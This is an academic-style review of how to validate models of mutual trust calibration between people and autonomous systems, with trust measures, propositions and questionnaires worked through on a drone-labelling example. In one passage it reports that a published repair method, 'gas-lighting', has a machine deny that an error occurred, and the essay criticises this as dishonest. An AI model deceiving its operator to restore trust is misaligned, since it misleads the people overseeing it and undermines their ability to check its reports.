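# Validating Models of Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-Autonomy Teams

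## Trust, trustworthiness and what it means to validate a model

A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and one machine agent who have separate roles and depend on each other to reach a shared goal. For example, an operator might work with a drone that photographs vehicles and labels each one as military or civilian. The operator either accepts the label or checks the photograph herself. If the drone is right 70% of the time but she believes it is right 90% of the time, she overtrusts it by 20 percentage points and will accept wrong labels that she should have checked.

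Research on trust in machines has mostly treated the machine as fixed and the person as the one who has to learn how far to trust it. Some newer models let both sides adapt. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes teams in which the person and the machine continuously adapt their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour to each other, to the benefit of both trust and performance. A drone operator, for example, would learn from the drone's mistakes, and the drone would change what it shows her according to how much she appears to trust it. Whether real teams work like this is hard to test, because researchers cannot observe trust directly.

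### Belief, willingness and action

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because she expects that party to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor that party. Trust in this sense is an attitude, and it requires risk. Someone who cooperates with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal need not trust the colleague, since cooperating carries very little risk. Mayer and colleagues also distinguished trust from predictability. A superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but his staff won't take the risk of bringing him bad news.

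Trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party. Actual trustworthiness is how far that party has the qualities the task requires, and perceived trustworthiness is how far the trusting person believes it has them. The 1995 model names these qualities as ability, integrity and benevolence, and *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) applies them to teams that include machines. Ability is competence in the domain, which the drone's 70% accuracy measures well enough. Integrity means holding to principles that the trusting person shares. For the drone, this might mean flagging the photographs on which its classifier is unsure rather than presenting every label with the same confidence. Benevolence, the disposition to act for the trusting person's good, is the hardest to apply to a machine, because any goodwill would seem to lie with the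 people who built or bought it. Tielman and colleagues consider it an open problem whether trust in a machine can be separated from trust in the people behind it. Because accuracy measures only ability, an operator could know the drone's accuracy exactly and still misjudge its trustworthiness.

Reliance is the observable act of delegating to another party or accepting its output. Here it means accepting a label without opening the photograph. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, placed trust in the middle of a chain that runs from beliefs through attitudes and intentions to behaviour. On this account, trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator with forty photographs waiting may accept labels she doubts, and one who is confident in her own eyesight may check labels she has good reason to believe.

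Trust calibration is the process of bringing perceived trustworthiness into line with actual trustworthiness. Overtrust leads to misuse, where people use a machine for work it does badly, and undertrust leads to disuse, where they don't use a good machine. Because calibration is a process, a test must show more than a single match between perceived and actual trustworthiness. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) restates the older standard that trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. For example, an operator who assumes that every machine is right 70% of the time will be correct about a drone with that accuracy, but she will undertrust a drone that is right 95% of the time by 25 points. A researcher who tested her only with the first drone would call her well calibrated.

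A trust violation is an action or omission that does not fit the trust currently placed in the party, so it depends on expectations as much as on conduct. If a drone gives three wrong labels out of ten, it violates the trust of an operator who expected one wrong label, but not of an operator who expected three. Trust repair covers acts meant to raise trust that is too low, and trust dampening covers acts meant to lower trust that is too high. Both are easy to misapply. For example, if the overtrusting operator loses some confidence after a bad mistake, an apology from the drone that restored her confidence to 90% would leave her trust further from the drone's actual reliability than it was after the mistake.

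### Inferring a state that nobody can observe

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, only its outcomes, according to a review of research on drivers, *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023). Researchers infer trust from people's reports, behavior or bodily responses, all of which have other causes too. For example, questionnaire answers also depend on how a person reads the questions, and reliance also depends on workload.

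The indicators also diverge. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that the trust people report can differ from the trust they demonstrate, depending on the mode of interaction and how the task presents risk. It also notes that much empirical work still records trust as one overall self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability. Whether a score of six out of seven for the drone is appropriate depends on the drone's accuracy. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, start from recent evidence that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, meaning that they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Their review of 22 studies found that researchers had not yet settled on common constructs for measuring appropriate reliance.

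### Paths over time, and paths that depend on each other

A static model predicts a level: operators with a 70% drone will end the day trusting it less than operators with a 95% drone. A dynamic model predicts the path by which they get there. Take a deliberately simple rule, invented for illustration, in which the operator's belief *b* moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome she sees:

*b* (next) = *b* + 0.1 × (outcome − *b*)

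The outcome is 100 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong label lowers her belief from 90 to 81, while a right one raises it only to 91. On average, her overtrust shrinks by a tenth with every photograph she checks, so the gap of 20 points falls to about 7 after ten photographs and to between 2 and 3 after twenty. A rival rule might keep her belief at 90 until an especially embarrassing error, then drop it to 70 at once. Both rules end at nearly the same belief, so only measurements taken along the way can distinguish them. For this reason, Walker and colleagues ask for trust to be assessed repeatedly, both before and while people use a system.

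The illustration also shows why calibration might stall. The operator learns the outcome only for labels she checks, and the more she overtrusts the drone, the fewer she checks. Walker and colleagues similarly point out that drivers who turn to other activities while the car drives stop seeing the behaviour they could learn from.

A dynamic model is mutual when each party's changes depend on the other's. Suppose the drone's software estimates how carefully the operator is checking, and prompts her to recheck doubtful photographs whenever she seems to accept everything. Her response changes the estimate, which changes the next prompt, and that prompt affects what she learns about the drone. If the operator merely improved with practice in the same week that an engineer updated the classifier, neither party would have adapted to the other.

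The drone might also hold artificial trust, an internal estimate of a teammate's trustworthiness that it uses to decide whether to rely on her, for instance whether to accept her correction of a label. A test of a fully mutual model therefore needs four quantities, the trust each teammate places in the other and the trustworthiness of each. An evaluator can count the drone's errors to assess its trustworthiness, but the human's trust in it is hidden. An engineer can often read the drone's trust value directly from memory, but Tielman and colleagues point out that nobody has a ground truth for the human's trustworthiness.

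### What a measure has to pass

A measure is reliable when it gives consistent results as long as nothing relevant has changed. It has predictive validity when it forecasts a later outcome that researchers care about. For example, a trust score taken in the morning might forecast how many labels the operator accepts in the afternoon. Construct validity is the degree to which the measure captures the concept it is said to measure. Predictive validity is not enough to establish it, because a score that reflected tiredness instead of trust could also forecast how many labels the operator accepts.

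Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, introduced construct validity for attributes that have no single accepted criterion, and trust is one of these. They proposed spelling out the network of laws in which the attribute occurs, deriving predictions from it, and checking whether the scores match them. They imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, and the claimant has to look for results that would distinguish the two, such as whether the scores correlate with ambition in other settings. A critic could similarly object that a trust questionnaire measures a liking for gadgets.

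The procedure works only among people who mean roughly the same thing by the word. Cronbach and Meehl observed that if one researcher takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second need not convince the first. Trust research has the same problem. de Visser and colleagues define trust as a continuous process of setting and updating an "interaction policy" towards another agent in risky situations, which is much closer to behaviour than the 1995 definition of trust as a willingness. If the operator began accepting labels less often, that would be nearly direct evidence of falling trust under the 2023 definition, but only a hint of it under the 1995 one.

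A measure meant for a dynamic model must also be sensitive to change, which can conflict with reliability. Test developers usually prefer scores that stay the same from one occasion to the next. According to Cronbach and Meehl, whether such stability counts for or against a test depends on the theory of the attribute. If the attribute should fall after a blunder, an unchanging score is a bad sign. They preferred to retest people after a deliberate intervention. For example, if coaching raises a test score but leaves schoolwork unchanged, that counts against the test. For trust, the equivalent would be a warning after which the operator gives lower trust ratings but goes on accepting every label, although a heavy workload could explain the same pattern.

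Walker and colleagues judged that the methods in use often lack objectivity, reliability and validity, and named construct validity as the main criterion for any such method.

### What a model has to pass

A model's fit to the data used to build it is weak evidence that the model is valid. With enough adjustable parameters, the simple updating rule above could fit almost any operator's trust over a morning. A harder test is to fix those parameters and predict the trust of new operators. Cronbach and Meehl applied the same principle to theories that researchers revise after a failure: the revised theory needs testing on new data, because it may describe only the quirks of the first sample.

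The model must also predict better than alternatives, including simple ones. If a model in which the operator's trust never changes predicts her reliance just as well, the updating rule has not improved the prediction. For a mutual model, the important comparison is with a one-sided model, in which the operator adapts to the drone but the drone would behave the same with any operator.

Intervention is another way to test the model. If trustworthiness drives trust, raising the drone's accuracy from 70% to 95% halfway through the day should change the operator's trust in the direction and at about the speed that the model predicts. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes the typical experiment as one in which researchers manipulate the tool's trustworthiness and measure how much people rely on it.

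Computer simulation alone meets none of these demands. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), whose subtitle describes its framework as empirically validated, reports a calibration error of 8.93 when the simulated team has a high workload and 33.20 when the robot is unreliable. The operators in these teams are software, so the figures show what follows from their programmed rules. That is useful to know, but the figures can support conclusions about people only after they are compared with data from people.

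### Why the measure comes before the model

de Visser and colleagues write that good measures of trust and trustworthiness are essential for validating models of mutual calibration. The reason is that no experiment tests a model by itself. It tests the model together with the claim that the scores reflect trust, and when the prediction fails, in the words of Cronbach and Meehl, "any link in the chain may be wrong." The measure may miss the attribute, the theory may be false, or the experiment may have given the theory no fair chance.

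An experiment published by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw in 2023 shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. About 160 people supervised four simulated drones with automatic target recognition. The experimenters set the drones' accuracy in advance. For half the participants, all four drones were always right, and for the others, one of the four was right only 70% of the time. Only some participants received information about the drones' accuracy. Among the rest, trust ratings did not differ significantly between the faulty drone and the perfect ones.

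Suppose a model had predicted that the uninformed participants would discover the faulty drone for themselves. The rating scale is unlikely to explain why that prediction failed. Informed participants used the same scale to rate the faulty drone far below the others, so it can register a difference of that size. They also checked that drone's labels more often than the rest, which suggests that they were not only repeating what the experimenters had told them. Uninformed participants checked all four drones at similar rates. Without the informed group and the label checks, we could only have guessed whether the scale was at fault. The results still leave open whether people do not learn such things or whether the session gave them too little to learn from.

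Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) also argues that even a successful, replicable test of a theory may be false if the measures lacked construct validity. This danger is greatest where the measure and the model share an assumption. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often a person follows the machine's predictions. A drone might infer the operator's trust from how often she accepts its labels, and adjust its messages until she accepts 70% of them, which is also the share it gets right. If a researcher then scores calibration by comparing her acceptance rate with the drone's accuracy, the experiment is bound to succeed. Yet if she accepts labels at random, then out of every hundred she accepts on average 21 wrong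 ones and rejects 21 right ones. The index would show perfect calibration after she and the drone had adapted to each other, even though she cannot tell right labels from wrong ones.

Researchers have to develop a measure of trust alongside a theory of it. Cronbach and Meehl argued that neither a test nor its theory can be perfected first, because the evidence bears on both at once. In their example, people first took the thermometer seriously because its readings roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. Its regular relations with melting points and gas pressure later made it a better guide to temperature than touch. Investigators likewise need to check a measure in clear cases before relying on it in uncertain ones. For the drone, they would need to show that a trust score falls when hardly anyone would dispute that trust has fallen, such as after the operator has watched ten wrong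 labels in a row, before using the same score to decide whether she and the drone are calibrating each other.

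## Theory: what the models predict

However well trust is measured, a model can be tested only if some possible result would count against it. The 2023 account of mutual calibration by de Visser and colleagues builds on an earlier model of how trust develops between people and machines over months or years. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) presented that earlier model in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, along with ten propositions for others to test. They had in mind future robots with humanlike social abilities, and they said the model was not yet ready for computational implementation. Their term "robot team" also covers software agents, so it includes an operator and her drone.

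### Goodwill and working rules

The central idea is relationship equity, the goodwill that two teammates gain or lose through their past interactions. De Visser and colleagues took it partly from research on couples, in which psychologists plot a running total of positive minus negative expressions. If the drone warns the operator about glare before she wastes time on a bad photograph, it raises the equity between them. If it repeats a mistake that it promised to correct, it lowers that equity.

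The goodwill balance affects how each teammate interprets later events. A pair with plenty of goodwill may withstand a trust violation, while even a small one may shake a pair with a negative balance. Teammates lean on formal work agreements when goodwill is low and rely more on informal habits when it is high. A formal agreement specifies who owes what to whom, and under what condition. For example, the drone might have to ask the operator to confirm a label whenever its confidence in that label falls below 80%.

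### Passive and active calibration

Passive calibration happens when teammates simply watch each other work. The operator forms a view of the drone's ability, integrity and benevolence and predicts how it will perform. She weighs the risk under the current rules and settles on a trust stance, her attitude to trusting the drone with this task. She may then tighten or relax the rules. As they work, she compares what she sees with what she predicted and uses the difference to correct her view for the next round. The drone assesses her through the same steps. De Visser and colleagues expect these corrections to reduce miscalibration overall.

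Active calibration adds deliberate attempts to change what a teammate believes. To do this, the drone needs a theory of mind, here an estimate of what the operator believes about the drone, and an estimate of its own performance. If it estimates its accuracy at 70% and her belief about that accuracy at 90%, it can warn her. But if it overestimates its accuracy at 95% while her belief is still 90%, it will conclude that she undertrusts it by 5 points, when she actually overtrusts it by 20, and will try to raise her trust. The model assumes that teammates are sincere and benevolent, but a sincere and benevolent drone can still make this mistake.

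Goodwill and calibration can also have opposite effects on trust. Suppose the drone is right 95% of the time for a month, until a scratch on its camera reduces its accuracy to 70%. Passive calibration should lower the operator's trust, but a month of goodwill should soften the effect of each new error and keep her trust up. De Visser and colleagues do not say how much goodwill slows the correction, so a quick fall and a slow one would both fit the model. Before running this test, a researcher would have to specify how quickly trust should fall.

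### Seeing a violation coming

The model uses signal detection theory, which sorts predictions by whether the predicted event happened, to decide when the drone should act. In an example with invented numbers, an operator expects every label to be right, so each wrong one violates her trust. The drone makes 30 errors in 100 photographs and warns her about some of its labels.

| | Wrong label | Right label |
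|---|---|---|
| Drone warns her | 24 hits | 14 false alarms |
| Drone does not warn her | 6 misses | 56 correct rejections |

After a hit, the drone can refer to its earlier warning. The drone most needs to repair trust after a miss, which de Visser and colleagues suspect may be the most common case in real teams. A false alarm may help by prompting the operator to guide the drone more closely, although repeated false alarms could reduce her trust. A correct rejection requires no special action.

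De Visser and colleagues also count unusually good performance as a violation, which complicates the scheme. A drone that gets a difficult label right by luck may need to dampen trust, while one that gets an easy label wrong may need to repair it. Both events would be misses if the drone predicted neither, so a researcher also has to record whether it performed better or worse than expected.

According to Proposition 6, hits and correct rejections make miscalibration less likely, while misses and false alarms make it more likely. But the effect of a single label depends on the operator's starting belief. Suppose an operator believes that a drone is right 90% of the time, when it is actually right 70% of the time. Under the simple updating rule from the previous section, a miss cuts her error from 20 points to 11, while a correct rejection raises it to 21. If she starts at 50% instead, a miss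 increases her error and a correct rejection reduces it.

De Visser and colleagues could answer that the proposition concerns the drone's general skill at giving warnings. In the table, the drone is right on 56 of the 62 labels without a warning (about 90%) but only 14 of the 38 with one (about 37%). An operator who believes 90% of the unwarned labels is therefore well calibrated on them, even though 90% would be far too high for the drone as a whole. To test the proposition fairly, researchers would need to measure an operator's trust in warned and unwarned labels separately.

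### Which of the ten propositions could fail

Proposition 1 advises designers to give a robot a "relationship equity bank", a running balance that rises with each positive act and falls with each negative one. If a drone with such a bank proved no better a teammate than one without it, that would mainly be evidence against the design. Seven other propositions are predictions that researchers could test once they could measure the variables.

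| Proposition | What to record | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Low equity leads to more formal agreements | Equity before the team sets its rules; number and strictness of the rules it adopts | Teams with low equity adopt no more rules than teams with high equity |
| 3. High equity leads to more informal collaboration | Equity; share of requests and handovers that follow no formal rule | The share does not rise with equity |
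| 4. Teammates return each other's behaviour, for better when equity is high and for worse when it is low | Equity; the acts of both teammates, with times | One teammate's act does not affect the other's next act, or equity makes no difference |
| 5. Calibrated trust raises equity and miscalibrated trust lowers it | Perceived and actual trustworthiness; equity afterwards | Equity changes no differently after calibrated and miscalibrated periods |
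| 6. Anticipating violations correctly makes miscalibration less likely | Expectation before each label; warning; outcome; later trust in warned and unwarned labels | A drone that warns skilfully produces no better calibration than one that warns at random |
| 9. Transparency helps to calibrate trust | Accuracy of the information; gap between perceived and actual trustworthiness before and after | Accurate information does not narrow the gap |
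| 10. Explanation helps to calibrate trust | The same, with explanations varied separately from other information | Accurate explanations do not narrow the gap |

Propositions 2 and 3 could seem to succeed even if goodwill had no effect, because teams that have worked together for a long time may have built up goodwill but have also had time to learn which rules they can do without. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could vary small courtesies between operator and drone while keeping their experience and the drone's accuracy the same. Proposition 5 is likely to fail in the short run because an operator who accepts wrong labels is miscalibrated but has no reason to think less of the drone until somebody discovers the errors.

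No single result could contradict the second part of Proposition 4, that harmful feedback loops "may occur" when miscalibration persists. De Visser and colleagues attribute the effects in Propositions 9 and 10 to the same cause, accurate information about the robotic partner. The methods overlap as well, because they list explanations of errors both as a way of repairing trust and as a form of transparency, and also give explanation its own category. If the drone says that it mislabelled a truck because of glare, a researcher could count the message as a test of Proposition 7, 9 or 10, and should choose which before seeing the results.

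Under Proposition 7, repair acts increase trust if they are "appropriately timed" and in proportion to the violation. If an apology fails, a defender of the proposition can always say that it came too late or was too slight. The list of repair methods includes an apology that the drone delays until it next faces a similar situation, so both immediate and delayed apologies could count as well timed. The proposition could fail a test only if researchers fixed the right moment in advance and measured the severity of the violation independently of the drop in trust, for instance by the minutes the operator lost. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) cites a review in which apologies worked better soon after the violation, which would be a reasonable starting rule for timing.

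Even then, a rise in trust would not show that the repair had improved calibration. In the teams simulated in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, the highest trust coincided with the worst performance.

Proposition 8, on dampening, is also worded so that it is hard to refute. According to it, dampening makes trust more resilient by "appropriately adjusting expectations" before an error, but de Visser and colleagues do not define resilience. A researcher might compare how far trust falls after the same error with and without a warning beforehand. But if an operator has already lost most of her trust, it cannot fall much further, so a small drop could be mistaken for resilience. The researcher would need to measure her trust before the warning, after it and after the error, and check whether the warning brought her expectations closer to the drone's actual accuracy.

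By 2023, de Visser and colleagues acknowledged that reviews had found that trust repair, dampening and explanation were not always effective, and they called for better predictive models.

### Scoring goodwill

Four of the testable propositions depend on a value for relationship equity, and the 2020 paper gives two ways to calculate it. In most places, equity is the net result of positive and negative acts so far. But de Visser and colleagues also write that, in practice, it is "best understood as the area under the curve" of that running total. The two methods can give very different values.

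Suppose two operators each experience three good events and one bad one, each worth one point. The bad event comes last for one operator and first for the other. If each event takes one unit of time, the area is the sum of the running totals.

| Order of events | Running totals | Final total | Summed area |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, +, − | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 2 | 8 |
| −, +, +, + | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |

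If goodwill is the final total, the two operators should react the same way to the next violation. If it is the area, the operator whose bad event came last has four times as much goodwill and should be more forgiving. The area gives most weight to early events, because the first event is part of all four running totals and the last is part of only one.

The summed area is also an odd measure of goodwill because it can rise after a bad event. After three good events it is 6, and the bad event then raises it to 8 because the net total is still above zero. This contradicts Proposition 1, under which the balance falls with each negative act. The area would keep growing even if nothing further happened, since each uneventful round adds another 2. The net total fits the propositions better, but it does not capture any effect of the order of events.

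To choose between the net total and the area, researchers could give the two operators a few uneventful rounds, so that the latest event was equally neutral for both, and then have the drone make the same error with each. An equal fall in trust would favour the net total. A smaller fall for the operator whose early events were good would favour the area, although a lasting first impression could produce the same result.

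The research on couples and teams that inspired the idea suggests a third score, the ratio of positive to negative behaviour. Both operators have a ratio of 3 to 1. If that pattern continued to 40 events, the ratio would stay the same while the net total rose from 2 to 20, so only the net total implies that long acquaintance protects a team.

Someone also has to decide which events are positive. If the drone prompts the operator to recheck a photograph, it may log the prompt as helpful while the operator finds it annoying. De Visser and colleagues describe equity as both a cumulative assessment of past acts and an emotional resource, but an event log captures at most the acts. In 2023, they reported that efforts to quantify equity were under way.

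### Definitions that a test has to settle

In 2020, de Visser and colleagues deliberately left open how to measure trust, because disciplines measure it differently and an open model is easier to apply. As a result, if trust ratings stay flat after a violation but the operator begins to check more labels, one laboratory could report that the model failed and another that it succeeded. In their research agenda, de Visser and colleagues call for self-reports, behaviour, observation and neurophysiological measures to converge, and for new measures designed for teams of people and robots.

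Some of their wording also needs correcting. They define trust repair as behaviour "aimed at increasing trustworthiness" and dampening as behaviour aimed at reducing it, but they seem to mean perceived trustworthiness. Under the literal definitions, an engineer who retrains the classifier is repairing trust, and the drone could dampen trust by labelling photographs badly. Their list of repair methods includes "gas-lighting", in which the machine states that no error occurred. That might restore the operator's confidence, but a drone that lied to her would have less integrity than before.

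They also define miscalibration in two ways, as an error about a teammate's trustworthiness or as an error about one's own. A drone that overrates itself is therefore miscalibrated even when the operator judges it correctly, so anyone testing Proposition 6 has to specify whose error counts.

The 2023 paper's definition of mutually adaptive calibration is ambiguous too. De Visser and colleagues define it as the two sides continuously adapting to each other "to optimize trust and team performance", which could describe either an aim or a result. If it is an aim, a team that constantly adapts and gets worse still qualifies. If it is a result, adaptation that fails to improve trust or performance falls outside the definition, so no experiment could show that mutual calibration harms a team. Researchers can avoid the problem by recording adaptation, calibration and performance separately. The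 same paper describes calibrated trust as a match with *machine* trustworthiness, which omits the machine's trust in the person, the other half of a mutual model.

The two papers also define trust differently. The 2020 model uses the 1995 definition of trust as a willingness, while the 2023 definition involves an interaction policy that is explicitly "discrete", so the two definitions can produce data with different shapes. Suppose the operator has three policies: accept every label, check the doubtful ones, or check them all. Her belief in the drone could fall from 90% to 80% without changing her policy, until one more error led her to check every label. Her willingness could fall a little with each error. A researcher who saw a long plateau followed by a jump would need to measure both her policy and her willingness to know whether her trust had held steady.

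One of de Visser and colleagues' examples shows why validation needs good measures of both trust and trustworthiness. In a 2023 study, people questioned a moral adviser that was based on the language model GPT-3 and appeared as either a humanlike robot or a web client. They rated both versions as highly trustworthy but had little intention of relying on such an adviser in future. Trustworthiness ratings alone would have suggested that they would use it.

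### Rival accounts and where they differ

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) drew on Chiou and Lee's relational account of trust, in which trust grows out of repeated dealings between parties whose goals may conflict. Chiou and Lee use a table of each party's choices and their outcomes, called a situation structure, to show whether the two only need to coordinate or one has to give something up for the other. The 2020 model, by contrast, assumes that teammates share a goal.

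The committee quotes Chiou and Lee as saying that calibration alone does not ensure better performance, and that it does not matter when the performance of the person and that of the machine are highly correlated. If the operator and the drone each label the same 70 photographs out of 100 correctly, she will get 70 right whether she follows her own judgment or the drone's. If each still labels 70 correctly but she is right on all 30 that the drone gets wrong, knowing when to trust it could bring the team to 100. Experimenters could keep both accuracies at 70% and vary only the overlap. The 2020 paper calls calibration crucial for optimal team performance, which suggests a benefit in both conditions. The relational account predicts a benefit only where the errors differ, and the arithmetic supports this prediction for accuracy. Calibration might still save the operator time by reducing pointless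 checks.

The committee also suspects that distrust is more than low trust. An operator might admire the drone's accuracy and still look for signs that somebody has hacked it. The 2020 model places trust stances between open and closed, so an operator who scored high on both trust and suspicion would be hard to fit into it.

Work on interdependence starts from what teammates need from each other. The committee cites Johnson and Bradshaw for the idea of directability, the ability to influence others' behaviour and to be influenced in turn. Verhagen, in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, describes a hierarchy that runs from complete independence to required interdependence, where teammates can do the job only together. For example, an operator who can read the photographs herself may choose whether to use the drone. If the photographs are infrared images that she and the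 drone can interpret only together, she has to work with it even if she doesn't trust it.

This suggests an experiment with four groups, combining high or low goodwill with optional or required dependence. Proposition 2 predicts that teams with low goodwill will write more formal rules. An interdependence account would predict more rules wherever the work requires closer coordination, even when goodwill is high. The 2020 model could accommodate this, because its teammates assess risk before they agree on rules, but none of its ten propositions covers the effect of dependence.

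McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, treat trust as part of a cycle. Characteristics of the person, the machine and the setting affect trust and team processes such as planning and monitoring. Trust and these processes produce results, which affect the next performance episode, a stretch of work with its own goal and feedback. For the drone team, an episode might be one batch of photographs. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers who test the model of Mayer and colleagues mostly neglect its feedback loops, and they see a similar gap between theory and testing in research on trust in automation and AI. A test of CHAI-T would have to track how one batch affects the next.

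A test would also have to consider the stage of the relationship. McGrath and colleagues suggest that an AI system's explanations may be critical early on and matter less once the team is established, whereas Proposition 10 says only that explanations help. Researchers could introduce the same explanations to some teams in the first week and to others in the tenth. An equal benefit in both groups would count against the suggestion that explanations matter less later. If only the first-week teams benefited, Proposition 10 would need a limit. However, CHAI-T is flexible enough to accommodate many failed predictions, because McGrath and colleagues expect each application to need its own "recipe" for trust and cite a count of more than 470 possible ingredients. The framework also covers only the person's trust in the machine.

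In Webb and Hunt's outline of what they call trust satisficing, a team aims for trust that is good enough for the situation, and the required level changes during a mission. Each robot keeps one model of its trust in others and another of their trust in it. If trust is too low for the task, the team can try to raise it, or it can lower the requirement by giving a person more control.

Suppose an operator knows her drone is right 70% of the time. It has been mapping an empty building and now has to fly near civilians. She has made no prediction error and the drone has not violated her trust, so the calibration loops of the 2020 model have nothing to correct, although reassessing the risk could still lead her to change the rules. Webb and Hunt would expect a good team to hand control to the operator without changing her trust in the drone. If the new task required 85% accuracy, raising her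 trust to 85% would make her overtrust the drone by 15 percentage points.

Webb and Hunt also expect trust to drift without any distinct event, for instance as the robot moves closer or further away. A balance that changes only with positive and negative acts would stay constant during that time. Researchers could test whether trust drifts or stays constant by measuring it frequently over an hour in which the drone changes its distance but makes no errors and sends no messages.

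## Questionnaires: whether self-reports can follow trust over time

The simplest way to find out whether an operator's trust changes during a mission is to ask her repeatedly. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. But researchers usually give the most popular questionnaire only after a block of work or at the end of the session. A model of trust calibration needs a series of ratings, and a score of 5 has to represent the same level of trust in the tenth rating as in the first.

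### From a list of words to a score

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published that questionnaire in 2000. They used cluster analysis to group words related to trust in machines, then drew 12 statements from the two clusters they found. Five express distrust ("The system is deceptive") and seven express trust ("I am confident in the system"). People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust, and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust answers, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12.

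To validate a questionnaire, researchers check whether its items give consistent results, whether the answers group together as expected from the theory, and whether the score differs where trust should differ. Scharowski and colleagues did this for the Jian scale with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and one of the two machines performed badly. The bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car, in a staged scene, seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and 4.10 for the good car and 2.06 for the bad one. The scale can therefore detect an obvious difference. However, the study compared people who watched different videos, and nobody's trust in a single machine had time to change.

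Factor analysis tests whether a given number of underlying quantities, called factors, can account for the correlations between questionnaire items. Scharowski and colleagues used three common indices of fit to compare one factor with two, and found that one factor fit worse.

| Index | One factor | Two factors | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.887 | 0.952 | at least 0.95 |
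| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.157 | 0.103 | below 0.06 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.085 | 0.051 | at most 0.08 |

A two-factor model fit much better, though still not well by the second index. The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the original −0.95. Both scores were internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust (alpha approaches 1 when the items rise and fall together). Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report the two scores separately and never combine them.

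McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, reached a different conclusion from similar results. In January 2023 they gave the scale to two samples of 270 people, who read short descriptions of AI applications such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans. They also found two factors, but still considered the overall score a suitable measure of trust because alpha for all twelve items was 0.94. That is a weak reason, because alpha can be high even when the overall score averages two unrelated things. If six items all correlate at 0.7 with each other, six more do the same, and the two sets are uncorrelated, alpha for the twelve items is still about 0.85.

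Both teams acknowledge that the second factor might come from the wording, since people may answer negative statements differently regardless of what they think of the machine. Researchers could test this by adding negative statements that express low trust without suspicion, such as "I lack confidence in the drone". If these group with "deceptive" and "underhanded", the negative wording probably produced the second factor.

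The choice of score matters when researchers follow trust over time. An operator who admires the drone's accuracy but fears somebody has hacked it might give 6 to every trust item and 5 to every distrust item. A colleague who is lukewarm about the drone but suspects nothing might answer 4 and 2. Their overall scores are 4.75 and 4.83, so a researcher who saw only those scores would think the two felt much the same.

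The last item, "I am familiar with the system", causes a further problem in repeated use, because agreement with it should rise with practice even if trust does not. If a new operator's answer to it goes from 1 to 7 and her other answers stay the same, her overall score rises by 0.5 and her seven-item trust score by almost 0.9. McGrath and colleagues found that this item correlated only 0.33 to 0.39 with the total, far less than any other item. Researchers tracking trust should probably leave it out, or at least report it separately.

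### Broader and shorter scales

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) singles out two newer questionnaires for their explicit links to theory. One is Ullman and Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, designed for robots, which has 16 items on performance and moral qualities. According to Tielman and colleagues' summary of Malle and Ullman (2023), performance covers reliability and competence, and morality covers transparency, ethics and benevolence. The measure can therefore record a loss of trust in the drone's honesty that is unrelated to its accuracy.

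People may also skip any item that they think does not apply to the machine. This is sensible for a single rating, since an operator may find it absurd to call a drone sincere, but it can make comparisons between sessions misleading. Suppose that in the first week she gives the performance items an average of 6 and skips the moral ones. By the tenth week she has decided that the moral items do apply and gives them an average of 4, while her performance average is still 6. If there are equally many items of each kind, her overall score has fallen from 6 to 5, although she has not lowered any of her earlier ratings.

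The Trust of Automated Systems Test, which Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, uses nine items to measure how well people understand the system and how well they think it performs. Its developers tested how well this two-dimensional structure fitted the data and compared the scores with those from existing trust measures. Kohn and colleagues classify it as a measure of perceived trustworthiness. An operator could give a system a high score and still be unwilling to accept a label without looking at the photograph.

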